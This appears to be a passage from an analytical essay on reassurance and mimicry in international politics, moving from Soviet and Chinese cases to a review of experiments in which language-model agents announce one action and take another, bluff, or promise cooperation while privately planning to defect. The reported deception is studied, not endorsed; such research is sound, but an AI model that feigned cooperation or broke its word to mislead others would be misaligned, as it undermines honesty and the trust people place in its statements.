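The state of the Soviet economy makes Gorbachev's motives harder to judge. Snyder (1988) attributed the new foreign policy to the need for economic reform and to the interests of the intelligentsia, Gorbachev's main political supporters. A greedy leader might also have wanted a pause in the arms race to rebuild the economy. Such a leader would have had less reason to empower people who wanted lasting cooperation, and much less reason to give up Eastern Europe.

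### China since the 1990s

China cooperated with the United States and most of its neighbours while it was relatively weak. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and signed a declaration on peaceful conduct in the South China Sea in 2002. It also settled most of its land borders, accepting about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed from Tajikistan.

A greedy China would also have had good reasons to cooperate. Trade made the country richer, and quiet land borders let it concentrate on the sea. As Yoder notes, some observers pointed out at the time that cooperation helped China avoid containment and keep growing, whatever its aims. Suppose a China with aims compatible with America's would have cooperated 95 percent of the time, and one with incompatible aims 90 percent. An observer who began with a trust of 0.50 should then have raised it only to 0.51.

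China's later conduct is more informative, but mainly about its intentions in the region. From late 2013, it built artificial islands on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. President Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but by 2018 American officials were reporting missiles there. China's earlier restraint there therefore seems to have depended at least partly on weakness, and its neighbours have good reason to discount similar assurances.

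Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push to control these waters: natural resources, regional military power, control of trade routes and national identity. The United States cares little about the islands themselves but a great deal about the military balance and the trade routes. If a China that accepted the wider international order would have pursued these claims 70 percent of the time, and one that rejected it 95 percent of the time, then pursuing them would lower trust only from 0.50 to 0.42.

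Britain faced a similar puzzle in the late nineteenth century, when the United States challenged it over several disputes in the Americas. As American power grew, these disputes ended in America's favour, and the two countries then found that they agreed on most wider issues. Yoder suggests that China might likewise become easier to work with once it has what it wants near home, if its other aims are compatible with America's. But waiting to find out could mean conceding the South China Sea and perhaps Taiwan. By then China would be stronger, and the United States would be less able to act on what it had learned.

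Threatening language is also hard to interpret. In Yoder's account, China used to play down its claims to avoid opposition and now stresses its willingness to fight for them to win concessions. Both peaceful and greedy governments can gain by exaggerating their resolve in a dispute, so China's threats may overstate how far it would go.

McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reforms might one day help the United States and China to build trust. The Soviet collapse makes this less likely, because Chinese leaders have often cited it as a warning against political liberalisation.

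### What cases cannot settle

Historians often infer a government's type from the same conduct they use to test the theory. If Gorbachev counts as a security-seeker because he gave up Eastern Europe, then that sacrifice cannot also be independent evidence that only security-seekers make such sacrifices. Hitler's private statements avoid this problem because they came before the agreements. The evidence on Khrushchev is more ambiguous. Bowen treats the troop cuts as sincere, and so counts Washington's dismissal of the 1956 cut as a mistake. Someone who gives more weight to the Berlin ultimatum could call the dismissal sensible caution.

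A more basic difficulty is that the models compare what two types would do in the same position, while we can observe only what one government did. We don't know what a greedy Soviet leader would have done when faced with the economy of 1985. If such a leader would also have cut the army, the cuts revealed little about Soviet intentions, however sincere Gorbachev was.

Scholars have also tended to choose striking cases. Germany's deception ended in a world war and Gorbachev's concessions helped end the Cold War, but neither outcome shows how often reassurance or mimicry succeeds. Bowen's sample is broader, with five gestures that Washington judged correctly and four that it misjudged. But all nine were Soviet gestures toward the United States, so they may reflect the habits of one pair of rivals.

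Some mimicry probably goes unnoticed in the historical record, because a greedy state that copies peaceful behaviour and never gets a good chance to attack will look like a security-seeker.

Failed reassurance between two security-seekers is just as hard to recognise, because weapons built out of fear look like evidence of greed. If one of them makes a concession and the other ignores it, a historian may conclude that the concession was a trick or that the receiver was hostile. Some governments will have been too frightened to make a gesture at all, and historians will never know they considered one unless someone wrote the idea down.

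## What language-model agents do when they can feign cooperation

Researchers can put a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through the same situation many times, change one condition, and read the plan it writes before it acts. Historians have no way to rerun a crisis with a greedier government in charge. Several researchers have used this method to see how often models announce one thing and do another.

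### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and then publicly signaled its intentions and privately chose an action. It picked both the signal and the action from the same 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000, hidden from the models, and counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

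| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signalled | Stopped short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude comes closest to an agent that keeps its word at low stakes and breaks it at high ones. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time and went further only 3 percent of the time. It went further than it had signalled in 70 percent of its actions at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and then exploiting it.

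The figures don't fully support that reading, because they are broken down by what Claude did rather than what it signalled. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy cities. That turn counts as a high-level broken word, even though the signal was much milder. A rival needs to know how often mild signals were honest. Payne's percentages imply that in every 100 turns, Claude took about 15 middle- or high-level actions that went beyond its signal. Even if all 15 followed mild signals, Claude broadly kept about four mild signals in five.

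The matching rule is also much looser at the low end of the scale. A model that signals large military exercises (40 points) and then launches a full-scale assault (80 points) counts as having matched its signal. Near the top of the scale, most options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more between games than the other models' did. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its average action rose from 78 points to 200. In one, it repeatedly did less than it had threatened, then launched nuclear strikes on the 19th turn. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 had signalled exactly the strikes it chose, so it surprised its rival by carrying out a threat. A simulated accident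 then turned the strikes into all-out war. The deadline games also had more alarming storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### How the rivals responded

Each model could see its rival's signals and actions from the previous five turns. Rivals rated Claude's signals highly credible 51 percent of the time and not credible 8 percent of the time. Payne concludes that the rivals failed to adapt to Claude's deception, but their ratings were fairly reasonable if Claude's actions matched most of its mild signals.

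Rivals de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions and 27 percent of explicit conditional threats. Restraint was no more effective, and Claude treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness and escalated.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, so it is unknown how rivals would have responded. The mildest action the models took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did in 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game gave the models little reason to concede. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so two peaceful players could not both do well, unlike in a stag hunt. Some scenarios also included a warning that the player would lose its allies if it backed down.

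A rival saw each signal only on the next turn, alongside the sender's action, so a false signal could not make the rival less wary before that action. It could only affect the sender's reputation. Although the tournament shows that these models sometimes do more than they signal, it is therefore a poor test of whether they would feign peace to make a rival lower its guard.

### False messages in simple games

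*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in simple two-player games, with 144 trials per model in each of five conditions. The model chose between two options and wrote the other player a message, which could affect the choice that player then made. The instructions did not mention deception.

The main game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a model gains by misleading its opponent. All 18 models misstated their choices in at least some conditions. Eleven did so more often in matching pennies than in a game where every outcome was worth nothing, and eleven did so more often when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came too late to affect it. The highest rate was about 50 percent, at which the other player can learn nothing from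 the message.

Matching pennies leaves no room for cooperation, so a false message there is a bluff rather than a false reassurance. In the stag hunt, which is closer to the subject, a model said it would cooperate and then took the safe option in 244 trials, about 9 percent of the total, and did the reverse in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models went back on their word to protect themselves. If so, they behaved like a frightened security-seeker that asks for cooperation but does not dare to offer it, and a rival could easily mistake them for greedy.

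Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to lie more selectively, doing so when it could help them. Most of the 18 models are several generations old, so current models may well be even more selective.

### Private plans and public promises

Models also break promises they did not choose to make. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned a public promise to each of nine models in six games, then let the model choose its action. The models broke 56.6 percent of the promises, usually without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. An agent may therefore betray its partner without having planned to deceive anyone.

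A second experiment let the models make their own promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play ten-round games in groups of five. They ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

One of the six games works like a five-player prisoner's dilemma. The agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. But an agent always gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive meal, since the others pay most of the extra cost. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2, agents promised the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one in 96.7 percent of their announcements. In over 90 percent of these cases, the agent's private plan was already to order the expensive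 meal. This is mimicry in its simplest form, although the instructions encouraged it by telling agents to maximise their outcome and asking separately what they would do and what they would say.

Agents can break most of their announcements without feigning cooperation. Llama agents playing each other in the same game broke 98.4 percent of theirs, but they did it by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They ended up with almost 3 points each.

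The models' honesty depended heavily on the payoffs. In a game where the group's reward depends on its least generous member, so agents do well to match each other's effort, GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3 percent of its announcements and Claude broke none in 1,000. The same model can therefore behave like a greedy type in one game and a security-seeker in another, so inferring its aims from a single game is risky.

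Agents also made fewer false promises when nobody believed them. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 in the restaurant game, about nine in ten first-round announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, both models announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although neither had become more cooperative. The ratings measured whether an agent did what it said, not whether its rivals trusted it to be peaceful.

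A lone Llama agent did badly in these groups. It averaged 0.02 points among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62 each, and 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37 each. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, these payoffs imply Llama ordered the cheap one in about half of its rounds with Claude and three in ten with GPT-5.2. The gaps lasted all ten rounds.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. Llama cooperated more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this. When it played with GPT-5.2, its share of cheap meals rose from about 31 to 47 percent. But Llama agents playing among themselves ordered the cheap meal even though everyone had announced the expensive one. Some of Llama's losses may therefore come from a habit of cooperating rather than from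 believing false promises.

### Whether free messages change what the other side does

Copying a reassuring gesture is worthwhile only if the receiver responds to it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. In half of the games, each side sent a short message before every round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages also raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

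The increase extended to the prisoner's dilemma, where messages that take no points to send should make no difference to players who care only about their own points. If these agents cooperate because of friendly words, a greedy agent could gain by sending some. However, much of the change came from agents no longer switching actions after every round. Without messages, more than 90 percent of the agents based on one model, Qwen, did this. Lorè and colleagues measured how steady the agents' actions were but did not measure whether their messages were honest.

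In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) came closer to a game with hidden types by instructing each agent to be cooperative or selfish without telling its partner which. Across 26,880 games with four models, messages tended to reduce cooperation when at least one agent was selfish, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. Selfish agents may have revealed their selfishness in the messages or used them to exploit their partners, but we can't distinguish these explanations from cooperation rates alone.

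Honest messages can fail too. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn or mislead the others. At least one of the others entered the room in 94 percent of runs. The rate was about the same whether the informed agent misled the others or steered them away without giving a reason. It differed only when the agent disclosed the danger. In 27 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models, tried to help by steering others away without explanation, which had little effect.

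### The missing price

In all of these experiments, the sender gives up nothing at the time by sending a false message. The experiments can show whether a model will pose as cooperative, but not how large a sacrifice would stop it from doing so. There appears to be no published experiment in which language-model agents with hidden types give something up to send a signal.

The closest test of feigned cooperation is a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Each agent privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and its rival can challenge the claim. A challenger gains 4 if the claim is false and loses 2 if it is true, so it is indifferent when one claim in three is a bluff. Agents bluff at that rate in the equilibrium the paper calculates, and the same logic applies when expansionist agents copy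 a reassuring gesture only some of the time. The language models varied in how they played. But agents in this game exaggerate their strength rather than offer reassurance, and they can make any claim without first giving anything up.

Other work studies costly signals without using language models. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) derives a condition for separation in a theoretical model where AI agents can overstate their abilities. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives hidden types different signalling costs, as in Spence's labour-market model, but its players are simple learning algorithms.

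Kydd's two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes ran with students, would be a natural test for language models because it predicts the stakes at which greedy types should stop copying the cooperative first move. The models' private plans might also show whether an agent cooperated to betray its partner later or was just being agreeable, though a written plan may not reflect what produced the choice.

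The restaurant game could also charge agents points for each promise to order the cheap meal. Each Claude agent earned about 0.62 points more per round alongside Llama than it would have if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. If false promises produced all of that gain, a charge above 0.62 points should stop them. If the agents kept making them anyway, they were probably not weighing the charge against the gain.

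Even then, the payoffs would be points in a prompt, so a model that loses them gives up nothing it will need later, whereas a state that disbands a division does. The instructions or the payoff table also set the model's type, peaceful or expansionist, or else the researcher has to guess it from behaviour. Small changes of wording can matter as much as payoffs. When Taylor and Bergen added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight of the 18 models misled their opponents significantly less often and GPT-4 Turbo stopped altogether, although lying was worth as many points as before.
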